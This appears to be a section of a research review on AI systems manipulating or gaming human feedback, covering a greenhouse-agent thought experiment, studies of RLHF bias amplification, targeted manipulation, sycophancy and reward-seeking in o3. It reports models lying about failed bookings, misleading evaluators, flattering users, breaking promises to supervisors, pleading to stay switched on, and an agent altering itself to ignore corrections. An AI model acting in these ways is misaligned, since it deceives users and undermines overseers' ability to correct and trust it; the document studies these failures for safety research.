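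Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight standards either leads to undesirable influence in some case or is too cautious to be useful. Designers have to trade one fault against the other, and the authors suspect that no straightforward solution exists. More data wouldn't change this conclusion, because the analysis already assumes that designers know every reward function and how each action would change the person. The examples are tiny and invented, so they show that each standard can fail, but not that it would fail often. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

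Developers already choose between these standards implicitly. Training a recommender system on clicks resembles using the real-time standard. Training a language model on people's comparisons of finished answers resembles using the final standard, because people judge each answer after it may have flattered or persuaded them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) identifies two ways in which alignment methods assume that people stay the same. Some methods target a fixed set of values, which is close to the initial standard, while personalised assistants target whatever the user seems to prefer now, which is close to the real-time standard.

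### Which feedback the agent should accept

An agent could examine how each message came about and disregard any it obtained by manipulation, instead of choosing between versions of the grower. Demski has worked on a form of this idea, beginning with a distinction between partial and complete feedback.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback is partial. People can score what happens, but they can't comment on the agent's hypotheses about what the scores mean. No series of scores can rule out the hypothesis that whatever the user will reward is good. With complete feedback, people can correct any part of the system, so the user could tell the agent that this hypothesis is wrong. Demski describes complete feedback in terms of logical induction, a theory in which beliefs are like prices in a market of competing traders. Feedback is complete if the trainer can add any trader to the market.

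Such an agent would also act on feedback it expects. If it predicts that the grower is about to tell it to do nothing, it stops at once. If that's too soon, the grower can plan to say "do nothing from now until I tell you otherwise" instead. But an agent that acts on all the feedback it expects could also act on praise it would get by flattery. Demski therefore wants it to have a notion of *legitimate* feedback. It would accept all the feedback it has already received, but people would train it not to trust future feedback it would get by manipulating them.

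An agent that discounts illegitimate feedback may modify itself to ignore such feedback in future, and it may be wrong about what is legitimate. If it instead accepts all feedback, it may gain from manipulating people. Demski leaves open whether a design can avoid both incentives.

Suppose the greenhouse agent emails the grower an accurate article about a new blight. The grower reads it and types "let the back room go cold". But the agent has learned a crude rule that any change of mind after one of its own emails is illegitimate, and it has altered itself to ignore such changes, so it keeps heating the room. The grower types "I meant that". This message also comes after the email, so the rule makes the agent ignore the correction too. An agent without any such rule would have obeyed the first message, but it might also have noticed that flattering the grower all winter would bring it easier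 instructions.

Treating past and future feedback differently doesn't remove the difficulty. The agent can foresee that it will accept a manipulated message like any other. By its present standards that would be a mistake, so it has a reason to change itself or cut the cable before the message arrives. The agent in Everitt and Hutter's board game ran from the expert and the fool for a similar reason.

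If the agent wrongly accepts a message, the grower can usually send another, but the grower can't get through to an agent that has wrongly stopped listening. This favours an agent that errs towards listening, with limits on what it can do to the grower. The argument is weaker when the grower has been manipulated so thoroughly that they no longer want to correct anything, as with Bob.

Demski also acknowledges that, even with complete feedback, a hypothesis inside the system might start with enough weight to affect what the agent does, and lead it to manipulate people into strengthening that hypothesis. People would have to notice this and give feedback against it. In the greenhouse, the grower would have to do this while being manipulated by the agent.

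### Preferences formed through interaction

The dilemma assumes that some of the grower's wishes are free of the agent's influence. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 question whether people's preferences are ever free of influence from the systems they use.

Kanwal and Tran describe preferences in four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The grower might want to go to bed, want a lower gas bill, think of themselves as someone who never gives up on a plant, and value security. Any of these could produce tonight's message. The layers also change, over a lifetime or within an hour, and choosing can itself change them. People often value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. According to the research Kanwal and Tran review, this happens most when the original preference was weak or uncertain. An agent that asks only when it can't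 tell what the grower wants may often ask when the grower doesn't know either, and its questions are then more likely to change the answer.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, although the probabilities were identical. The greenhouse agent can ask "Shall I save the seedlings?" or "Shall I spend another £40 on gas?" Both questions are honest, and neither wording is obviously the neutral one. The July version of *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the general problem, in which a system that helps to construct preferences becomes part of the process that generates its own signals.

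Kanwal and Tran therefore treat alignment as a control problem. In their view, designers should regulate how an AI system affects the development of people's preferences, and keep that development coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on good information, protected against manipulation and empowering for the person. These conditions have to work together. The grower who wants only a lamp has coherent preferences, and might endorse them on reflection after a winter of praise. The conditions on information and manipulation would have to exclude this case, so someone must decide what counts as manipulation. The approach makes designers take responsibility for influence they might otherwise overlook, but it also gives whoever sets the limits considerable power over what people come to want.

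*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) argues that a long relationship with an agent affects both a person's preferences (the reward function) and their perceptions (the reward signal). A grower who has become fond of the agent may want different things from it, and may rate the same work more highly. The agent can't tell from higher ratings alone which has happened.

*Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on "bidirectional alignment", covers how people adapt to AI as well as how developers adapt AI to people. The roles it lists for people include overseers and also subjects, who are vulnerable to persuasion and manipulation. The grower is both, and so is badly placed to notice the agent's effects on their own judgement. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, suggests that no single mechanism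 is likely to be enough. It recommends combining parts inside and outside the agent, with regular monitoring for as long as the system runs.

For the terminal, the outside part could be a friend who compares the grower's messages from October with those from March. The friend might notice a change the grower had missed. But the friend couldn't tell from the messages alone whether the agent had informed the grower or worn them down, and would also need a record of everything the agent sent and did in between.

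## Manipulated feedback in language model training

In RLHF, a language model usually writes the answers that people compare. It can therefore affect its feedback much sooner than the greenhouse agent, which might need a whole winter to change what one grower types.

### A model that shapes its own preference data

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied what happens when a model's better answers also contain a bias. Suppose the greenhouse agent offers the grower two heating plans each evening, and the better plan always recommends the same brand of heater. The grower picks that plan because it is better for the tomatoes, but the comparison records only which plan was chosen. A reward model trained on many such choices learns to favour the brand along with good heating. Training the agent with that reward model then makes it recommend the brand every time.

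Hahm and colleagues built a model with this correlation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on two kinds of answer that they had instructed another model to write. The biased answers were accurate and safe, and used the word "AI" in almost every sentence. The unbiased ones left the word out and told the user to do something harmful, with no warning. They wanted the model to give both kinds about equally often when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". In tests, its answers were biased 42.4 per cent of the time on such prompts and 11.8 per cent of the time on others.

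They then applied ordinary RLHF, with GPT-4.1 in place of human raters. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers formed a training pair. Only the higher-ranked answer was biased in 41.21 per cent of the pairs, and only the lower-ranked answer was biased in 0.12 per cent.

Training on these pairs raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 0.194 to 1.00, both with a separate reward model and with a method that learns from the pairs directly. Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the language model write N answers and returning the one with the highest score. This *best-of-N* selection raised the share from 0.20 with one answer to 0.60 with sixteen. The quality of the answers also improved, so a developer who tracked only quality would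 have considered the result a success.

To check GPT-4.1's rankings, Hahm and colleagues asked 20 people to pick the best and worst of four answers, which gave usable results for 993 prompts. The best answer was biased and the worst was not in 36.05 per cent of cases, and the reverse was true in 1.31 per cent. Neither was biased in 58.41 per cent. So when exactly one of the two answers was biased, people preferred it about 96 per cent of the time.

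These raters made no mistake in preferring safe answers to dangerous ones. When two answers had similar content but only one contained the word "AI", GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it 79.4 per cent of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the answer with the word in 76.9 per cent of such pairs. The bias arose when the reward model inferred preferences from the raters' choices.

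### What the controls show

The trigger phrase turned out to be unnecessary. A version of the model that mixed good biased answers with bad unbiased ones on every prompt went from 45.4 per cent biased answers to 97.2 per cent under best-of-16 selection. Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If selection always returned a biased answer when one was available, the share with N answers would be

1 − (1 − 0.454)^N

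This gives 70 per cent for two answers and 91 per cent for four. Hahm and colleagues measured 65.0 and 81.6 per cent.

The bias grew only if it correlated with answer quality, though a weak correlation was enough. When biased answers were only slightly better, best-of-16 selection raised their share from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent. When biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, the share didn't rise. Nine other biases also grew under best-of-N selection, including praise for militarism, promotion of Tesla and Coca-Cola, and pleas by the model to stay switched on.

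Two further experiments separate the model's influence on the feedback from the simpler effect of its biased answers being better. In one, Hahm and colleagues used four reward models that other developers had trained and that the model had not influenced. In matched pairs, these reward models preferred the version with "AI" only 13 to 30 per cent of the time, yet best-of-N selection still increased the bias because the model's biased answers were better.

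The other experiment took fresh models without the correlation and trained them against reward models fitted to the first model's pairs. The bias rate rose from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in one fresh model and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in the other. This is the clearest evidence of influence through the channel, because the first model's answers affected other models through the reward models. The effect was much smaller than when both causes were present. In a separate test, replacing 5 per cent of an ordinary preference dataset with pairs in which only the chosen answer was biased reproduced the amplification under best-of-N selection.

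The learning process is riggable because the reward function it produces depends on what the model writes. Rigging can occur without the model planning it or having any information about its training. "Tampering" is a strong word for this, because the raters' judgement and the record of their choices stay intact.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Hahm and colleagues tried retraining the reward model on new answers from the improved model. For three rounds the bias grew about as before, but by the fifth it grew much more slowly. By then, both answers in most pairs contained "AI", so the reward model could learn little about the word from the comparisons. The answers also improved more slowly.

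Three kinds of reward model designed to resist exploitation gave a similar trade-off during reinforcement learning. In the table, the win rate is how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Reward model | Highest bias rate | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM, which averages several reward models | 1.00 | above 0.90 |
| RRM, which adds artificial comparisons to the data | 0.67 | 0.70 |
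| InfoRM, which discards information unrelated to the raters' choices | 0.59 | 0.64 |

They also tried to detect the problem by sampling 512 answers to each prompt and checking whether the answers formed two groups with different rewards. This flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary one. Only 44 per cent of the flagged prompts contained the trigger phrase, so the method is useful for screening at best.

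Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a correlation arises in normal training. Their main experiment used an extreme correlation, with safe answers on one side and dangerous instructions on the other. Their result with a weak correlation makes it easier to imagine one arising naturally. They also cite earlier evidence that reward models trained to favour truthful statements can develop a political leaning.

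### Training on users' approval

Two studies from 2024 had already looked at models that earn approval they don't deserve. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. After each round of conversations, training made the answers that earned a thumbs-up more likely.

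| Conversation | What earns approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | News that the booking worked | To lie about it, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The user's good mood after trying it | To leave out the risks |
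| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background notes suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the notes on other users described independent people. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to these gullible or dependent users and to behave properly with everyone else. A further test showed that the notes didn't have to mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

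Targeting on this scale is hard to notice. If a model misbehaves with 2 per cent of users, someone who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. The targeting model scored about the same as the model they started with.

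One remedy was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. This barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations but improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Another remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

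Williams and colleagues considered calling this "feedback tampering", a term Everitt and Hutter had used for manipulating users into giving better ratings. They chose "feedback gaming" to keep "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in what a person values. They thought the model mostly exploited flaws in how users rate without changing the users' standards, although they accept that the mathematics is consistent with either description.

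The term "gaming" fits the false booking confirmation well. The user wants a ticket both before and after the lie, and gives a good rating because they can't see that the booking failed. The term fits less well when the model talks someone out of a trip, or into trying something that puts them in a better mood for the next rating. In those cases the model influences the sender, even if only temporarily, by changing what they want or do before they rate it.

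No real person took part, partly because such an experiment would be unethical. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and their argument depends on the claim that at least a few real users would rate in these ways. They also point out that paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about them.

### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

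Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used real people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot ratings. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

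Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about the stories, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They approved the trained models' work more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
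| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model trained on stories invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The model trained on programs wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

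Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on part of this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which examined the code. Their full account on ICLR Blogposts reports that the code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of them no longer contained the information needed to answer the question, so the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward models were not given the stories at all, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded good.

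Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment that used the general reward model. They used a newer model that could read whole stories, gave the stories to the reward model as well, and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The fall in the original experiment therefore also depended on other details of the set-up.

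Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, the training with the specific reward model, or the programming experiment, where they found milder cuts. Wen's team told them that limited information was part of the design, because human judges often lack the full text too. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentions this. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

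The remaining evidence is of errors in the ratings. People who could see real measurements approved wrong answers more often, much as OpenAI's raters approved the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. Nothing suggests that the models changed the evaluators' standards or how their answers were recorded.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

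OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes in the update that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift worse. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

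The checks before release missed the problem because they relied in part on the kind of signal that had helped to cause it. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. The users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because the users had reacted well.

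In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Doing so should penalise flattery that people come to regret. But a system that looks further ahead can also gain more by changing what people like, as Carroll and colleagues showed with the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

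The case shows errors in ratings at a very large scale. The clicks were sincere and reached OpenAI unaltered, and the developers decided how much weight to give them. OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the model had changed its users' preferences to win approval.

### Sycophancy in 2026

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured sycophancy in GPT-5.4-mini, which is smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026. The study compared the model's normal behaviour with its behaviour when instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and when instructed to do the reverse.

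| Instructions | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accurate when a user kept pushing a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

They then had about 400 people each use one version of the model, either to discuss policy or to get comments on their emails. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their finished emails were about equally good whichever version they had used. A developer who chose between these versions by user satisfaction would reject the most accurate one.

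The exact percentages depend on how researchers word their prompts. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing a claim as a question rather than a statement substantially changes a model's measured sycophancy. It also notes that the AI judges that usually score responses often haven't been compared with human judgement.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared their AI judge with human raters, and it agreed with the human majority on 275 of 299 examples. They counted a model's agreement with the user as a fault only where the user's claim called for correction. A description of the user helps a model suit its answer to that person, but placing one just before the question also raised this kind of agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models.

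They also checked whether human ratings favour agreement. In three large sets of comparisons, they measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, though agreement was often appropriate in those cases. For mistaken moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points among visitors to a public chatbot-ranking site and −2.3 among raters recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values. The tendency to favour agreement with mistaken claims therefore depends heavily on who the raters are and what they think the task is.

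Even a small tilt can matter, because training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved when this happens. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with a user's false claim, and let k measure how hard training pushes towards high reward. If training reaches its optimum, the new share is

p × A / (p × A + (1 − p) × C)

where A is the average of e^(k × reward) over the agreeing answers and C is the same average over the correcting ones. Sycophancy increases exactly when A is larger than C.

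If raters choose the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives agreement about 0.2 more reward. When 30 per cent of a model's answers agree at the start, training raises that share to 34 per cent with k = 1 and to 76 per cent with k = 10. When only 1 per cent agree at the start, the share reaches just 7 per cent with k = 10, so a model that already gives the correct answer with high probability is harder to corrupt. The formula applies to any trait, such as the use of the word "AI" in the tampering experiment. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that prevents the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible.

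The formula doesn't measure how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The table shows sycophancy scores averaged over the three models.

| Test | After learning from raw text | After imitating good answers | After training on preferences | Finished model |
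|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flatters the user when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before any training on preferences. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. In one of the largest increases late in training, the score for agreement with opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent after a stage in which automatic checks supplied the reward.

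These models are small, and their developers may have used more careful preference data, or trained on it less heavily, than a company competing for users would. Ratings could also have had an indirect effect. OpenAI says that the good answers a model imitates can come from existing models. If people's ratings shaped those models, the new model can learn their flattery before anyone rates it.

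## Whether trained models aim at the signal

When flattering answers score well, training makes a chatbot more likely to give them, even if it doesn't want good ratings or know that anyone rates it. The arguments about ideal reward maximisers rest on the stronger assumption that an agent predicts its signal and acts to raise it. Researchers disagree about whether training produces such agents, and in 2026 some began to measure whether it does.

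### Turner's objection

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a network's habits and need not become its goal. After the network acts, a learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's internal numbers, making actions that led to high reward more likely. The reward goes to the algorithm, and the network may never observe it. Suppose the greenhouse agent earned reward in training for every warm night. It might now have a habit of switching on the heater in the cold, a concern for the plants, or a desire for reward, any of which would have produced the same warm nights.

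The term "reinforcement learning agent" can mean either a network trained by a reinforcement learning algorithm or an agent that maximises expected reward by definition, as AIXI does. Dewey relied on the second meaning in arguing that a highly intelligent reinforcement learner would serve human goals only while doing so helped it get reward. Turner thinks this claim is wrong about reinforcement learners in general.

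Some theorems seem to support Dewey's view, because they show that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. One such algorithm keeps a table of how valuable each situation is and passes value back from a rewarding situation to those that lead to it. If taking a drug brings an enormous reward, value spreads back to buying the drug, and then to visiting the dealer. Turner points out that if this were bound to happen to every learner, your brain's learning algorithm could force you to become an addict. But a person who foresees addiction can refuse to try the drug, so its reward never changes them. Similarly, a greenhouse agent that already cares about tomatoes might never put a candle under the thermometer.

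Turner therefore thinks that both the easy and the hard problem of wireheading start from a misunderstanding. Turner argues that designers should ask which sequence of rewards would give a model good values, and is confident that skilful RLHF can produce such values without a formal scheme to stop the model hacking its sensors.

### Demski's reply

Demski agrees that trained agents don't, simply by definition, pursue reward, but sees a danger in that no feedback can count against a model that has learned to predict the feedback process. Such a model predicts the feedback, including its mistakes, at least as well as any equally competent model. The same is true of the hypothesis that "bridge" means whatever people label a bridge.

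Suppose the grower scores 100 nights and gets one of them wrong. An agent that does what is best for the plants earns 99 points, and one that correctly predicts the scores earns 100. Training then favours the second agent slightly. If the grower made no mistakes, both would earn 100, and training would not select against either.

Developers could add examples in which the agent loses reward for touching the circuitry. An agent that has learned to do whatever scores well would handle all of these examples correctly and might still manipulate the grower. Demski thinks designers are more likely to notice this problem if they first try to state formally what they want to teach.

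Turner answered that the timing of rewards may matter more than what developers reward. Suppose an agent comes to value making diamonds before it knows about its training. When it later learns about the training, its diamond-making already earns reward, so further training may do almost nothing to strengthen a new desire for reward. Turner also doubts that reinforcement learning selects among hypotheses about where reward comes from. It strengthens whichever parts of the network made the rewarded action more likely, even if those parts predict nothing.

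Demski disagreed, with low confidence, suggesting that each example may push a large network in nearly the same direction regardless of when it appears in training. The order of examples would then hardly matter, and a motive that fits the feedback better could still become dominant late in training. Demski thought this might be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. Turner replied that the argument is too broad, because an agent that cares about diamonds could set its own learning rate to zero, after which no reward would change it. Demski accepted that it might help to fix good values before a system is sophisticated enough to model its training, but had trouble imagining powerful tools for doing so.

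Language models don't fit Turner's example well, since their pretraining text describes graders and reward before reinforcement learning begins. But that text also describes people who keep promises and work carefully. Both kinds of motive may be available at the start of reinforcement learning, so the result may depend on which one training strengthens first.

### Wyeth on ideal and trained agents

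In March 2026 Wyeth considered whether conclusions about AIXI carry over to trained systems, and warned that having spent a career on AIXI might bias the answer. Today's language models don't receive rewards while they work. But developers want them to work on tasks for weeks and keep learning, and such a model could probably infer how well it was doing from changes to its own network. Developers might also put the rewards directly into its input. Wyeth thinks a system trained to succeed under these conditions would look a lot like AIXI, provided it cares about the rewards.

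Wyeth lists three ways in which a system might stop caring, or never start:

- Deployment differs from training. Rewards no longer change the network as they used to, so whatever it was pursuing stops making sense.
- The system reflects on itself and loses interest in reward. It continues to earn reward so that nobody modifies it, and acts on its new goal when it gets the chance.
- It always wanted something else that merely went along with reward during training. Its behaviour looks right until some change, such as a new year on the calendar, separates the two.

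After discussions with Cohen, Wyeth takes the second and especially the third less seriously. Developers have rewarded these systems for a very wide range of tasks, in changing conditions. Wyeth questions why a new date would break a system's goal but not its abilities.

Competence alone doesn't show that a system aims at reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. If someone moves the coin, the agent still runs and jumps well but goes to the wrong place, which shows that it learned the wrong goal. That agent had far less varied training than a modern language model, so Wyeth's argument could still hold for language models.

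Wyeth also cautions that statements about AIXI hold for real systems only approximately, and only as those systems become very capable. Conclusions that tolerate large errors might carry over, but a proof that an agent has exactly the right values probably wouldn't. Wyeth considers both a powerful reward maximiser and a powerful system with some unknown goal dangerous by default, so a wrong guess about the goal wouldn't make anyone safe.

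### How to measure reward-seeking

Højmark's team, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, studied *reward-seeking*, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The *grader* is whatever scores the model's output, such as a program that runs tests on its code. In the terms used for the terminal, the grader produces the signal, which is supposed to represent the wishes of users and developers.

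Reward-seeking differs from *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward by doing something the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each without the other. The boat that circled the lagoon hacked its reward but had no concept of reward. A coding model that considers faking its test results, but writes honest code because it decides a grader would notice, is seeking reward without hacking it.

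That second model behaves exactly like one that wants to write honest code. To distinguish them, researchers need to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Describing a different grader in the prompt doesn't work reliably, because models recognise the test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a model that chose the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

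The researchers therefore trained the beliefs into the models, in three steps:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, about a world in which the grader and another party want opposite things. In one version, the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in code and users prefer an explicit loop.
2. They trained one copy of a model on those documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. The documents never showed an AI model acting on either preference, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.
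3. They gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

grader gap = (how often the model does X when the grader wants X and the other party doesn't) − (how often it does X when the other party wants X and the grader doesn't)

If the first copy uses the compact form 70 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. The other party is essential because, in early trials without one, a model that heard what one authority wanted tended to infer that the others wanted it too, so nobody could tell whom it was trying to please.

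To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

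They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average gap for the choice between compact lists and loops rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Redwood had separately judged that the first model learned to seek reward faster.

### What happened to o3

The main experiment used four saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run trained abilities without any safety training, so these versions aren't the o3 that the public used. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average grader gap rose from the earliest version to the latest, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, the gap changed much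 less, so later versions had become more responsive to the grader in particular. The rise was clear on short programming tasks, but the evidence was mixed on two of the other main sets.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

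| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late version broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time. This rate barely changed with documents describing a grader who valued finishing, but fell almost to zero when the documents described one who valued honesty. In one case, the model's reasoning included both that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure and that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed, and it used the tool anyway. The grader gap also grew between the two versions in a scenario that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

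This is good evidence that the later model gave more weight to the grader, but it comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The extra training on documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations for the rise, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found that none accounted for it.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker. But the method took a lot of adjustment to work on the original models, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model could mean only that the documents or training settings didn't suit it.

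### Why varied training might matter

A network can earn high reward without any concept of reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every situation it meets in training. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, suggested in the essay *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a later Apollo Research paper by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including Meinke, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

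For example, suppose developers can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they use a single environment, all 10,000 can reinforce a habit that works only there. If they divide the attempts equally among 100 environments, only 100 can reinforce each local habit. Reasoning about the grader can help in every environment, so practice in one can carry over to the others. If a tenth of it carries over to each, this reasoning gets the equivalent of 100 + 0.1 × 9,900 = 1,090 attempts in every environment.

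*Physics of RL* explores this in a toy model where each attempt either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't. The outcome depends on how much better the model scores when it reasons about reward, how quickly each approach improves with practice, and how well the improvement carries over to other environments. Reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still take over if it gives an initial advantage and carries over at least as well as local skills, as long as the training is varied enough.

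The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. One is that if a model gets better at a task without thinking about reward, it gets no better at that task when it does think about reward. One commenter objected that reward-seeking may depend on skill at the particular task. Knowing that a grader runs tests doesn't tell a model how to write a program that passes them, so the model might do better to put all its effort into programming.

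Varied training environments also favour other general motives, including "do what the user asked". That motive works in as many environments as "do what the grader rewards", and both earn the same reward wherever the grader is accurate. Variety can therefore explain why a model stops relying on habits that work only in particular environments, but not why it chooses the grader over the user. Demski's argument may explain that choice, because only a model that predicts the grader's mistakes is rewarded for them. If that is right, developers could reduce reward-seeking by making graders more accurate, without making training less varied.

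### How far the evidence goes

The o3 results count against using Turner's objection to dismiss reward maximisers altogether. Reinforcement learning produced a model whose honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, and whatever values it had earlier in the run didn't prevent this. But the results are compatible with Turner's narrower claim that reward need not become the goal, since the early version had also learned from reward and its beliefs about the grader affected it much less. The results also don't test Turner's hope for skilful RLHF, because the run wasn't designed to teach good values.

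The study supports Demski's position more. The model moved towards the grader's preferences during training, as expected if a motive that predicts the feedback has a lasting advantage. But the study doesn't show that the grader's errors caused the movement. A reward-seeker also isn't yet the agent in Cohen and colleagues' argument, since using the grader's favourite kind of quotation mark doesn't interfere with the grader. The evaluator METR reported something closer to that argument in August 2026, when it concluded that OpenAI agents involved in a break-in during a security test seemed to want mainly to find out how the test was scored.

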